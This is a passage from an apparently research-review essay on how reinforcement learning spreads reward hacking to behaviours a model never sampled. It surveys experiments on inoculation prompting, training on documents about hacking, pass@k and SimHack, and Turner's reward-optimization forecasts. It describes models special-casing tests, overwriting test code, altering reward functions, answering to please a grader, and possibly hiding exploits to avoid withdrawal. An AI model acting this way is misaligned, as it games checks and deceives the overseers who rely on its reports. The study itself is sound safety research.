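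The largest penalty also cut gaming on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset by more than half. Khalifa and colleagues report this test only for the penalties, so their results don't show whether inoculation limits the spread to other tasks in reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both mention parallel work in which Azarbal and colleagues varied the prompts in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues report that this could reduce gaming.

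Removing the exploits did best because the model then had no exploit to sample. Removal requires a reliable check of every example, but only once, while a penalty requires a detector throughout training. In Countdown, comparing files is enough to detect exploits, since each one edits a file, but subtler gaming would be harder to catch.

### Honest answers that increased gaming

Inoculation makes the training prompt more permissive than the test prompt. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner did the reverse in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers.

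The team then sampled ten answers per problem and selected ones that a language-model judge classified as honest. They checked these by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 answers. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original system prompt and another copy without it.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the system prompt gamed less than before. The copy trained without it gamed significantly more, although it had trained only on honest answers. The team traces this to the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Because there was no system prompt to explain these thoughts, training made the model more likely to have them unprompted.

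To game a task, a model must consider gaming and then go through with it, and this training pushed the two steps in opposite directions. Suppose a model considers gaming in 4% of its attempts and goes through with it in half of those, so it games 2% of the time. The thought of gaming appears in 30% of the training answers, but none of the answers actually game. If training moves both steps halfway towards the data, the model considers gaming in 17% of attempts and goes through with it in 25% of those, so its gaming rate rises to about 4%. If the model instead starts by considering gaming in 90% of attempts and going through with it in 80% of those, the same training lowers its gaming rate from 72% to 24%.

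The results with other models fit this pattern. Training on the same 146 answers increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already gamed often before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more gaming than training with it.

The team also reports that the copy trained on honest answers without the system prompt gamed nearly as much as a copy trained only on hacks with the prompt. As one commenter pointed out, this is a weak comparison, because the copy trained on hacks was instructed to hack and so was in effect inoculated.

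This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on one kind of task, with a prompt swap that ordinary reinforcement learning does not involve. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner say this effect is almost certainly not why current models game their tasks. Their result suggests that even a perfect detector of gamed answers might not prevent gaming if something else in training leads a model to think more about it.

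### The unit that training strengthens

The same rewarded act can spread differently depending on its setting. In the inoculation experiments, changing one sentence in the prompt changed how the same responses spread. The update formula allows for this because it contains the probability of the response given its prompt. The response also includes any reasoning the model writes out. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so reasoning in which the model considers a hack and rejects it receives the same credit as the honest program that follows.

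Training therefore acts on a whole response in its context, and tends to spread whatever the context did not already make likely. The effects can also reach contexts that a developer would consider separate. For example, a model trained under a malicious system prompt can misbehave under a harmless one, presumably because the network represents the two prompts similarly.

Turner considers the experiment with honest answers a success for the reinforcement view, because the result depended on why the model chose an answer as well as which answer it chose. A commenter on the post separated two claims that this reading combines: that training strengthens the reasoning in the text, and that it strengthens the computation that produced the text. Gradient updates tend to make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same tokens, and that change could strengthen a different computation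 from the one that produced them.

The experiment shows how the two claims differ. The model wrote its thoughts about tests while responding to an instruction to pass them. That instruction was missing during training, so the model could not produce those thoughts by following it. Training must have strengthened something else that leads to similar text, perhaps a general habit of attending to tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning the prompt stays the same, so the update can strengthen the computation that produced the response, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

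Training the same model on the honest programs without the reasoning would show how much of the effect depends on the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test but had not run it. The bare answers in the MATS team's experiments were themselves examples of gaming, so they don't show whether honest answers can pass on the tendency without the reasoning.

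## Was the untried behaviour new to the model?

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model has read a large part of the public internet, including research papers on reward hacking and stories about machines that cheat their makers. An act that never occurs during a training run may therefore still be familiar to the model. The phrase "never tried" can mean three different things:

- **Never sampled:** no trajectory in the training run contains the behaviour.
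- **Never seen:** no stage of the model's training, including the text it first learned from, contains the behaviour or a description of it.
- **Out of reach:** the model is so unlikely to produce the behaviour that no realistic number of attempts would include it.

A behaviour that is absent from a model's training data can still be easy for it to produce, such as a limerick about a tax form that nobody has put into verse. A model may also have read about an exploit hundreds of times and almost never carry it out.

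Most experiments with language models show only that the behaviour was never sampled in training. The models that learned to game Countdown occasionally gamed other programming problems before training, and the exploit had mostly come from fine-tuning examples. The maze agents are an exception because they had no earlier training on text.

Sampling rarely proves that a model cannot produce a behaviour. If none of a model's 1,024 attempts contains the behaviour, the behaviour's probability could still be 0.3% per attempt, because at that rate 1,024 attempts would miss it about 5% of the time. At the same rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 300 cases.

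Suppose rewards for gaming make a model more likely to frame a colleague, but only because it once read about people doing so. This would be recall, an increase in probability that depends on the behaviour having appeared in earlier training. The update formula is the same with or without recall, because the inner product of two gradients depends only on the current weights, not on how training produced them. But a developer might prevent recall by removing some texts from the training data, which would not prevent spread to acts the model has never seen.

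### Reading about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reading about reward hacking is enough to change how often a model does it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of invented documents. One set describes Claude as always hacking its reward when it gets the chance, and the other describes it as never doing so and always following the user's intent. Neither set contains an example of a model hacking.

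The team continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, 149.9 million tokens for the set in which Claude hacks and 92.3 million for the set in which it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with reported faults, and told them that nobody would read their reasoning. Another model judged whether they had cheated and whether they had reasoned about maximizing reward. The table gives the rates for two of the models, in per cent.

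| Measure | No documents | Claude always hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, model XL | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Hacking, Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning about reward, model XL | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Attempts to overwrite a test, Haiku | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The two sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference between them comes from what they claim about Claude rather than from familiar tokens becoming more likely, the mechanism in Tomihari's account. However, hacking did not rise in the model labelled L, and the team could not explain why.

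The last row comes from a programming test in which the model could see the grading code, including comments that pointed out how to overwrite the test. The team ran it after a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer's format. At these rates, in 100,000 attempts the model would try to overwrite the test about 20 times without the documents and 90 times with the set in which Claude hacks. The documents made the behaviour more than four times as likely, but it could have occurred in a long training run without them.

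The team then replaced the format training with more realistic training, either on example conversations or with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This removed the most harmful effects. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or to within the margin of error. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Milder effects, such as agreeing with the user's politics, survived some kinds of training and tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. The team suggests this is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples.

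In an experiment closer to the question of untried behaviour, the team first trained models on example conversations until they hardly ever reasoned about reward, whichever documents they had been trained on before. The team then ran reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those trained on documents stating that Claude always hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Earlier training documents can therefore affect which behaviours reinforcement learning makes more common, even when an evaluation beforehand would find almost no sign of them.

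Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. The documents were far more numerous and concentrated than similar texts on the internet, and training on them reduced the models' general ability. The results show that a model can recall a behaviour from descriptions of it, but not how much of the gaming in other experiments comes from such recall.

### Does reinforcement learning create skills or only reweight them?

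If reinforcement learning could only make existing behaviours more or less common, the starting model would already have been able to produce every behaviour seen after training. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and programming problems by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for reweighting. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a run that the team followed step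 by step, the rate of solving a training problem at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

On one set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view using models whose pretraining data they knew. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning settles on one of the answer formats in the pretraining data, and not always the best one.

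These measurements provide little information about very rare behaviour. If training raised the probability of an act from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it both before and after training. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which averages over all the tokens of a response, and found that the original model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. If one step in a 500-token solution had a probability of one in a million, the solution's perplexity would be only about 3% higher than if that step had been certain. The average could therefore hide a single new step.

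Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman had closer control over what their model had learned. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an artificial arithmetic with eleven symbols in place of numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting value. It learned to solve these by reasoning forwards, by reasoning backwards, or by choosing between the two at random. The effects of reinforcement learning on longer problems then differed greatly depending on which of these it had learned.

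| Methods learned beforehand | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both forward and backward reasoning learned to pick the right one for each problem. The model that could use only forward reasoning stayed at about 11% accuracy on problems that suit backward reasoning, close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven answers. Its few correct attempts were probably mostly luck, so rewarding them taught it nothing about backward reasoning.

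### Combining known skills

A model might still do something new by combining skills it already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations, but their own results differ. Their model learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if its earlier training had included chains of two. Without those, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately.

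Other results are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each one but usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more reliably than the reverse. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters solved 74% of chains of three problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 46% after training on single problems. Because the model trained on single problems already solved nearly half of the chains, this result shows improvement in an existing skill and not a new one.

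Tasks that the model never solves at first are harder cases for the reweighting view. If every attempt fails, the update is zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks like this, where training with a reward for full solutions failed. Rewarding each test that a program passed gave the model something to learn from. When training then switched back to the reward for full solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that changing the training data can also get learning started, and that the gains can transfer to harder tasks the original model could not solve.

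These models reached a full solution through partial ones that they could already produce. Mild gaming could lead to tampering in the same way, if the two share enough steps. This is an inference from programming tasks, where the reward increases with each step towards the solution, and nobody has shown that gaming works the same way.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead used a teacher's solutions to help the model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability or just beyond it, fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. Plain GRPO changed it by −0.5 points on average, but the change varied from −18 points for a Llama model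 to +24 for a Qwen model, so plain reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

Of the 538 problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Chance explains some of these, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time. The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates skills, because the new solutions came from the teacher, just as most of the models in the Countdown experiment got their exploit from o4-mini.

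### When a rare action becomes common

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) wrote all of the pretraining data themselves, so they knew what the models had seen. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, the player has a key and a hammer and must open a chest. The key normally works, but fails at random 20% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

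The team varied how often the games showed a switch after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They scored each possible action instead of counting samples, so they could calculate the exact probability that a model would switch. They then trained each model with GRPO for about 100,000 attempts, on nine rules that each paired an obstacle with its usual tool.

When the switch had appeared in one of every 23 decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs learned it with small groups of attempts. When it had appeared in one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training cut the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The toy policy with separate logits behaves in the same way.

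Among 210 runs across the different levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch on all of them, and 19 learned to switch on some. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence here that training can greatly raise the probability of an action the model never sampled, because the team measured the probability exactly before and after training. They think the model learned a general skill of switching after a failure, but they did not examine its internal workings.

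The switch was not new to the model, however. Even the players that almost never switched in time tried the other tool after four failures, so the model had read games in which players switched on every rule. Training may have made the switch happen earlier in the game.

Before training, the team calculated how many groups should contain at least one successful switch, and this number predicted which runs would learn to switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. The total number of attempts predicted success less well. With 400 problems and 256 attempts at each, only 1 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 9 of 10 when the same number of attempts came in groups of 4 or 16. If 5% of locks have changed, only about 20 of the 400 problems can reward a switch, fewer than the 35 groups needed for a 50% chance. Showing the same 400 problems eight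 times made all 10 runs succeed.

Whether a model can learn a behaviour therefore depends on the amount of training as well as on the model itself. When the model switched at only one decision in 232, all the earlier runs had failed, but 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times as much training. For a switch ten times rarer, the team estimates that a run would need about 40 times the original amount of training to have an even chance of learning it.

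Repetition also determined whether the chance of a successful switch rose or fell on problems outside the training set. After 100 steps, it had risen 2.5-fold when each training problem was shown eight times, but had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value without repeats.

### Predicting when hacking will appear

If hacking in language models grows from what the starting model already does, it should be possible to predict it before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used programming problems with two loopholes. The model could define the function that tests its own program, or it could return the expected outputs for the visible examples.

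Deng, Bie and Ponomareva first estimated how often the untrained model would solve or hack each problem, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their simulator then imitates training without changing any weights. At each step it draws outcomes for some problems from the current probabilities, then adjusts the logits for every problem. They fitted these adjustments to a few real training runs, including how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others.

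They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight training set-ups. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. The prediction was exact for one set-up, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts there, in which case the method counts the last step as the onset.

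The starting rate alone was a poor predictor of the onset, since some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach it than models that hacked less. The order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem also mattered. More attempts per problem made the onset come earlier. Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step fixed, so more attempts meant more training data, while Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts fixed, which is why this result seems to contradict the one with the chest games.

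The simulator also estimates how hacking spreads from one problem to others. The three problems with the strongest estimated effect on hacking elsewhere all had answers that took harmful shortcuts, such as a list of memorized outputs. In the second loophole, openly memorized outputs were at first much rarer than programs that were simply wrong but passed the examples, yet they came to dominate training. Rewards therefore do not necessarily amplify the starting model's most common flaw.

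The simulator cannot represent a hack with a starting probability of exactly zero, because the hack's logit would be minus infinity and no finite adjustment could raise it. Deng and colleagues therefore replace estimates of zero with a small positive number. This is reasonable for a softmax policy, but it means the simulator assumes that every hack is already possible. The simulator also needs real runs on the same problems and a detector for the hack. Its accuracy shows that the growth of a known hack is fairly regular, but not whether training would lead to a kind of hack that nobody had listed.

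### An experiment that would separate spread from recall

To settle the question, a study would need a behaviour absent from all earlier training, a measured starting probability, and a training run in which no trajectory contains the behaviour. None of these studies meets all three conditions, but the chest games would need only a few changes to do so.

Suppose one rule is that a torch melts an ice wall. In the new corpus, this rule never changes, and no player ever tries another tool on the ice wall, however often the torch fails. The other rules do change, and players switch tools in those cases. Reinforcement learning then rewards switching for the other rules and leaves out the ice wall, so no trajectory can contain a switch there. The researchers calculate the exact probability of switching at the ice wall before and after training.

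A rise could still be an effect of training in general, so some models would train for just as long with a reward only for valid commands. To measure recall, the researchers would repeat both kinds of training with a second corpus, in which players sometimes switch at the ice wall.

| Corpus | Reward for switching on other rules | Reward for valid commands only |
|---|---|---|
| No switch at the ice wall | Spread and general effects | General effects |
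| Some switches at the ice wall | Spread, recall and general effects | General effects |

The gap between the two columns in the first row measures spread to a behaviour the model has never seen. If the gap is larger in the second row, the increase is due to recall.

Models trained on the second corpus would probably start with a higher probability of switching, which leaves less room for it to rise. The comparison should therefore use log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of switching and not switching), which have no upper limit. The experiment would also need many runs, because if a quarter of runs learn to switch, as in the study with the chest games, there is about a 6% chance that ten runs would all fail. Before training, the researchers could compute the kernel between the rewarded switches and the switch at the ice wall, then test whether it predicts the rise.

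This experiment would be much harder to run on a full-sized language model. Hu and colleagues' results imply that researchers would have to remove descriptions of the behaviour as well as examples, and cheating is too common a subject to filter out reliably. They could instead invent an act that no text can contain, such as disabling a fictional monitoring program with a made-up command. The model would already know how to edit files and stop programs, so only the combination would be new. The test would still be realistic, because tampering with a particular company's reward code is also a new combination of familiar steps.

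## Does the reinforcement view understate the spread?

The reinforcement view gives a reason to expect that some untried behaviour will stay untried. Applied to the pursuit of reward, the argument has four steps:

1. Policy-gradient methods compute their updates only from sampled trajectories.
2. Each update therefore strengthens only computations that the policy used in those trajectories.
3. Early in training, the policy does not use any computation that aims at reward.
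4. Training therefore does not teach the policy to seek reward.

The first step is true of on-policy methods, but each later step needs qualification. The further claim that a policy that doesn't seek reward will never tamper with it also needs qualification.

### What an update can strengthen

An update changes every weight that could have made the sampled action more likely, including weights that had no influence on the choice. Suppose a policy has a feature for whether the grader would accept an option, but the feature's weight is zero. The policy samples the only option with this feature, which had a probability of 0.1. If the step size times the advantage is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. The policy is now slightly more likely to choose options with the feature, including options on other tasks that it has never tried.

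If the feature had been zero for every option the policy considered, the update would not have changed the feature's weight. Updates can therefore give influence to any feature the policy represented during its attempts, even if the policy wasn't using it.

Turner accepted in November 2022 that reward does more than reinforce existing computations, and edited his essay accordingly.

Even if updates strengthened only the computations a policy had used, they could still make behaviours it had never tried more likely, because one computation can contribute to many behaviours. A child praised for solving three-digit sums by carrying becomes more likely to get a twelve-digit sum right, although she has never tried one. Similarly, a model rewarded after considering what the scoring checks could become more likely to game other tasks in ways it has never tried.

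Some computations serve only one behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can game its tests through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how it earns reward. Strengthening that habit should do little to make other kinds of gaming more likely.

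Broad training could favour more general computations. Turner noted in 2022 that learning to solve mazes and write sonnets could reinforce an agent's thoughts about reward on both tasks, while only the task itself would reinforce its own habits. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of 100 kinds of task. For each kind, it thinks about the grader in one attempt and relies on a habit specific to that task in the other 99. Over the whole run, it thinks about the grader in 100 attempts, about as many as use any one habit.

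This comparison assumes that what the model learns about the grader on one task carries over fully to the others. It also assumes that thinking about the grader improves the score, since otherwise such thinking has an average advantage of zero. Turner added that broad training equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities, so a motive to get reward is only one possible result.

### Does a policy start without thoughts of reward?

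In the 2022 essay, Turner considered why a robot that collects rubbish would not begin by thinking that putting rubbish away leads to reward. He replied by asking why a robot working in a blue room would not begin by thinking that putting rubbish away leads to blue walls. He saw no reason to expect either thought, and so no need to single out the one about reward.

This reply works better for a robot that learns from scratch than for a language model, which has already learned about reward from text. In his December 2025 post, Turner withdrew the argument that, because a system has not learned about reward early in training, it cannot come to seek it. He had been picturing a robot and had not yet understood how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins.

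Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. A model may have learned from its training text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may act that way once it believes it is one. Models have also turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritize reward by telling or training it to. Finally, a model that already has the concept of reward can think about reward, and training can then reinforce those thoughts.

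OpenAI researchers found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen over the course of some of their reinforcement learning. This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. For these models, the third step of the argument fails. The reinforcement view then gives no reason to rule out reward-seeking, and it explains how training could strengthen that behaviour.

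### Turner's defence

Turner still thinks that training will not produce systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake. He argues that researchers' observations of gaming don't count against this view, because "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour.

- **Reward optimization:** the system tries to raise the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number.
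- **Specification gaming:** the system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into its code.

Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. He had made a related objection to a comparison with Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats. Those people already wanted money, he argued, whereas an AI system does not start out wanting reward and is only updated by it.

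His main evidence about reward optimization is that the Claude model in the 2024 experiment rarely altered its reward function. He admits that this covers only tampering. A system could also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and researchers have no reliable way to test for that motive. Written reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for its own sake, but it may also be using "reward" to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

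The two kinds of behaviour can be hard to tell apart. In comments on the post, one reader gave the example of a model that was asked to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it read zero. The reader thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself. Another replied that the timer only supplies an input to the reward function, as a camera would, but accepted that there are probably borderline cases.

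The distinction matters less for untried behaviour. A model that doesn't value reward could still edit the file that holds its score, because it has learned to do whatever makes a task count as finished. So Turner could be right about motives even if training on milder gaming made tampering more likely.

### What would prove him wrong

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He predicts that no system will "spontaneously" become one through reinforcement learning. The prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

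- When it has a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward signal to completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or stored values, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. An unintended way of completing the task does not count.

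A second forecast is that the model got the idea from its reading. It fails only if the first forecast fails and at least one of three other conditions holds: researchers replicate the result in a model that had read nothing about AI, they show that the result persists after they reliably remove stereotypes of AI systems behaving badly, or a credible analysis shows that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

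The 70% threshold suits a claim about a system's main motive, but spread could be dangerous far below it. If spread led a model to tamper in one attempt in ten, the first forecast would still hold. But if those attempts earned reward, ordinary reinforcement could then push the rate past 70%, so the forecast depends partly on whether developers catch tampering when it first appears.

Turner does think someone could train a reward optimizer on purpose. He suggests telling a model to complete tasks in order to maximize a numerical reward, then training it on the resulting attempts, perhaps with that instruction left out of the prompt. This resembles the experiment in which honest answers increased gaming. Turner's method would work only if a motive the model followed under instruction spread to prompts without the instruction.

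### Novel acts and exploration

Some critics agree with Turner that current models do not pursue reward for its own sake, but still expect them to do untried things. A commenter on the December 2025 post argued that models such as o3 have become strongly disposed to solve the task, and sometimes do novel things that training never explicitly rewarded, such as tampering with test code, if these fit their concept of a solution. The commenter doubted that o3 would take control of its own reward if it could. But the model's concept of a solution is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so strengthening its disposition to solve tasks could still make training unsafe.

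This was one person's impression, and outsiders cannot check which acts OpenAI's training rewarded. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports a similar change. Earlier systems usually found hacks by accident while trying things at random. Recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then carry out a multi-step hack. A model that can work out a hack does not need to have sampled it before, as long as training has strengthened the reasoning that leads to it.

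Critics of the 2022 essay questioned how much exploration a policy needs before it can learn to seek reward. One commenter argued that a policy does not have to discover a reward button, because reward differs slightly from success at the intended task even in ordinary attempts. A model trained on human ratings can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which answer the person will rate highest.

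A small difference in score can make a behaviour much more common. Suppose a model thinks about the rater in 10% of its answers, and those answers score 0.2 points higher on average than the rest. If a single weight sets how often it does this and the step size is 0.1, the share reaches 90% after about 1,300 attempts. This assumes that the model already thinks about the rater sometimes.

Another commenter replied that an agent may first come to value completing the task, and then avoid situations where getting reward no longer means completing the task, as people avoid addictive drugs. Turner gave the example of an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and could enter a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change what it values, it can stay out of the maze, and no update will ever favour blueberries. A critic objected that an agent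 able to foresee the update could also foresee the reward, and would go for the blueberry. The outcome depends on whether the agent acts on the values it has already learned or on its predictions of reward.

Avoiding the maze protects the agent's values less securely when its behaviours share weights. Staying out prevents only updates on blueberries, and any update on raspberries can still change the probability of entering the maze, which is never exactly zero. To protect its values completely, the agent would also have to foresee these side effects.

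### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to measure reward-seeking directly. They define it as a model acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. One late version of an OpenAI model, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after seeing a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers.

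Models may distrust a claim in a prompt, so the team instilled beliefs by fine-tuning on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. They trained two copies of the same model. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewards a certain coding style $f$ and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The documents for the second copy reversed the two preferences. The measure is

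$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ shows what the grader rewards, $D$ shows what the other authority prefers, and $\neg f$ is the opposite style. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. The gap would be zero if neither preference affected the model's style, and negative if the model followed the other authority's preference instead of the grader's.

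The team applied this to several stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. The gap stayed small and comparatively flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the change was not a general increase in obedience. In a test where a model had promised not to use a restricted tool, the late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

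The team checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. For one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to hack as strongly.

The team invented the grader's preferences after the o3 training, so no reward during that run could have taught the model to follow them. Training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to find out what the grader wants and do it. The coding styles were familiar to the model, though, so the experiment shows a tendency spreading to new conditions rather than a new behaviour.

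The results do not refute Turner's forecasts. Writing code in the style a grader prefers is not an attempt to change the reward signal, and the definition does not distinguish a model that values reward from one that finds it useful. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is similarly cautious about o3 at the end of this kind of training. Responding to people who thought the model was simply after reward on its current attempt, the paper concludes that "we can't tell what it is."

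Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a model that seeks reward for the whole attempt, one that seeks only the reward credited to its current action, and one that wants to keep its influence over how the model behaves after release. These motives are hard to tell apart because all three could earn high scores in training.

Models with the same reward record could still differ in acts that training never included. According to the essay, a model that seeks reward as the training algorithm uses it would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if its tests failed and its recorded score was low. A model that wanted to keep its influence might leave the bug alone, since developers could catch the exploit and withdraw the model. Developers cannot tell from the reward record alone which motive training has produced.

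The essay argues that such motives are plausible because a simple goal that applies everywhere can be reinforced in more situations. But it says they are far from certain to arise, partly because inoculation prompting may help models score well without them. A commenter doubted the argument from simplicity, reasoning that wanting to score well gives a model very little information about how to solve a problem, so adopting that goal may hardly reduce what it has to learn.

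### A strong and a weak version

The reinforcement view can support a strong or a weak claim about untried behaviour. The strong claim is (b) from earlier, that only sampled behaviours become more probable. The weak claim is that updates can also make unsampled behaviours more probable, but how this effect spreads depends on the features and habits that earlier training built.

The strong version predicts that training a model on one kind of gaming will not make it more likely to game in ways it never sampled, and that an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses will not come to prefer blue crosses to red rings. The experiments on maze agents and on transfer between programming tasks count against this. The strong version fits better with the evidence on rare correct solutions to a single problem, which reinforcement learning often makes rarer.

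The weak version predicts that related behaviour will change more than unrelated behaviour, and that the same rewards will affect models with different histories differently. It fits the finding that hacking changed how Llama-3.3-70B reasoned about ethics only when earlier documents had linked the two. It is also closer to what Turner wrote in 2022, when he expected a fear of wolves to help an animal learn to run from bears. In the same footnote, he added that the kernel seems to adapt during training, so a network learns faster in directions similar to those it has already learned. Past reinforcement would then also affect how later updates spread.

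The weak version fits more of the evidence partly because it rules out little. If a model starts tampering, a defender can say that training built a habit of studying the grader. If the model never tampers, the defender can say that training built only habits of doing the task. The weak version also fits every outcome of the worked example, whatever features tampering had.

Suppose ten independent experiments each test whether some unsampled behaviour becomes more common. The strong version gives a rise a 5% chance in each experiment, and a weak version with no further detail gives it 50%. If none of the ten shows a rise, that result had a probability of 60% under the strong version and about 0.1% under the weak version, a ratio of about 600. If five show a rise, that result is about 4,000 times more likely under the weak version, even though the weak version doesn't predict which five.

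To make more precise predictions, the weak version needs a measurement, before the test, of what training has built. The kernel could supply this for individual responses, and the model of maze agents supplied it for preferences between objects. For language models, the grader gap is a step toward such a measurement because it measures a disposition that could affect many tasks. But nobody has yet used it to predict how often a model will later perform a specific act it never sampled.

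The strong version therefore understates the spread. The weak version allows for the spread but does not by itself give its size, which a developer needs in order to know whether a model will tamper.

### Good behaviour spreads too

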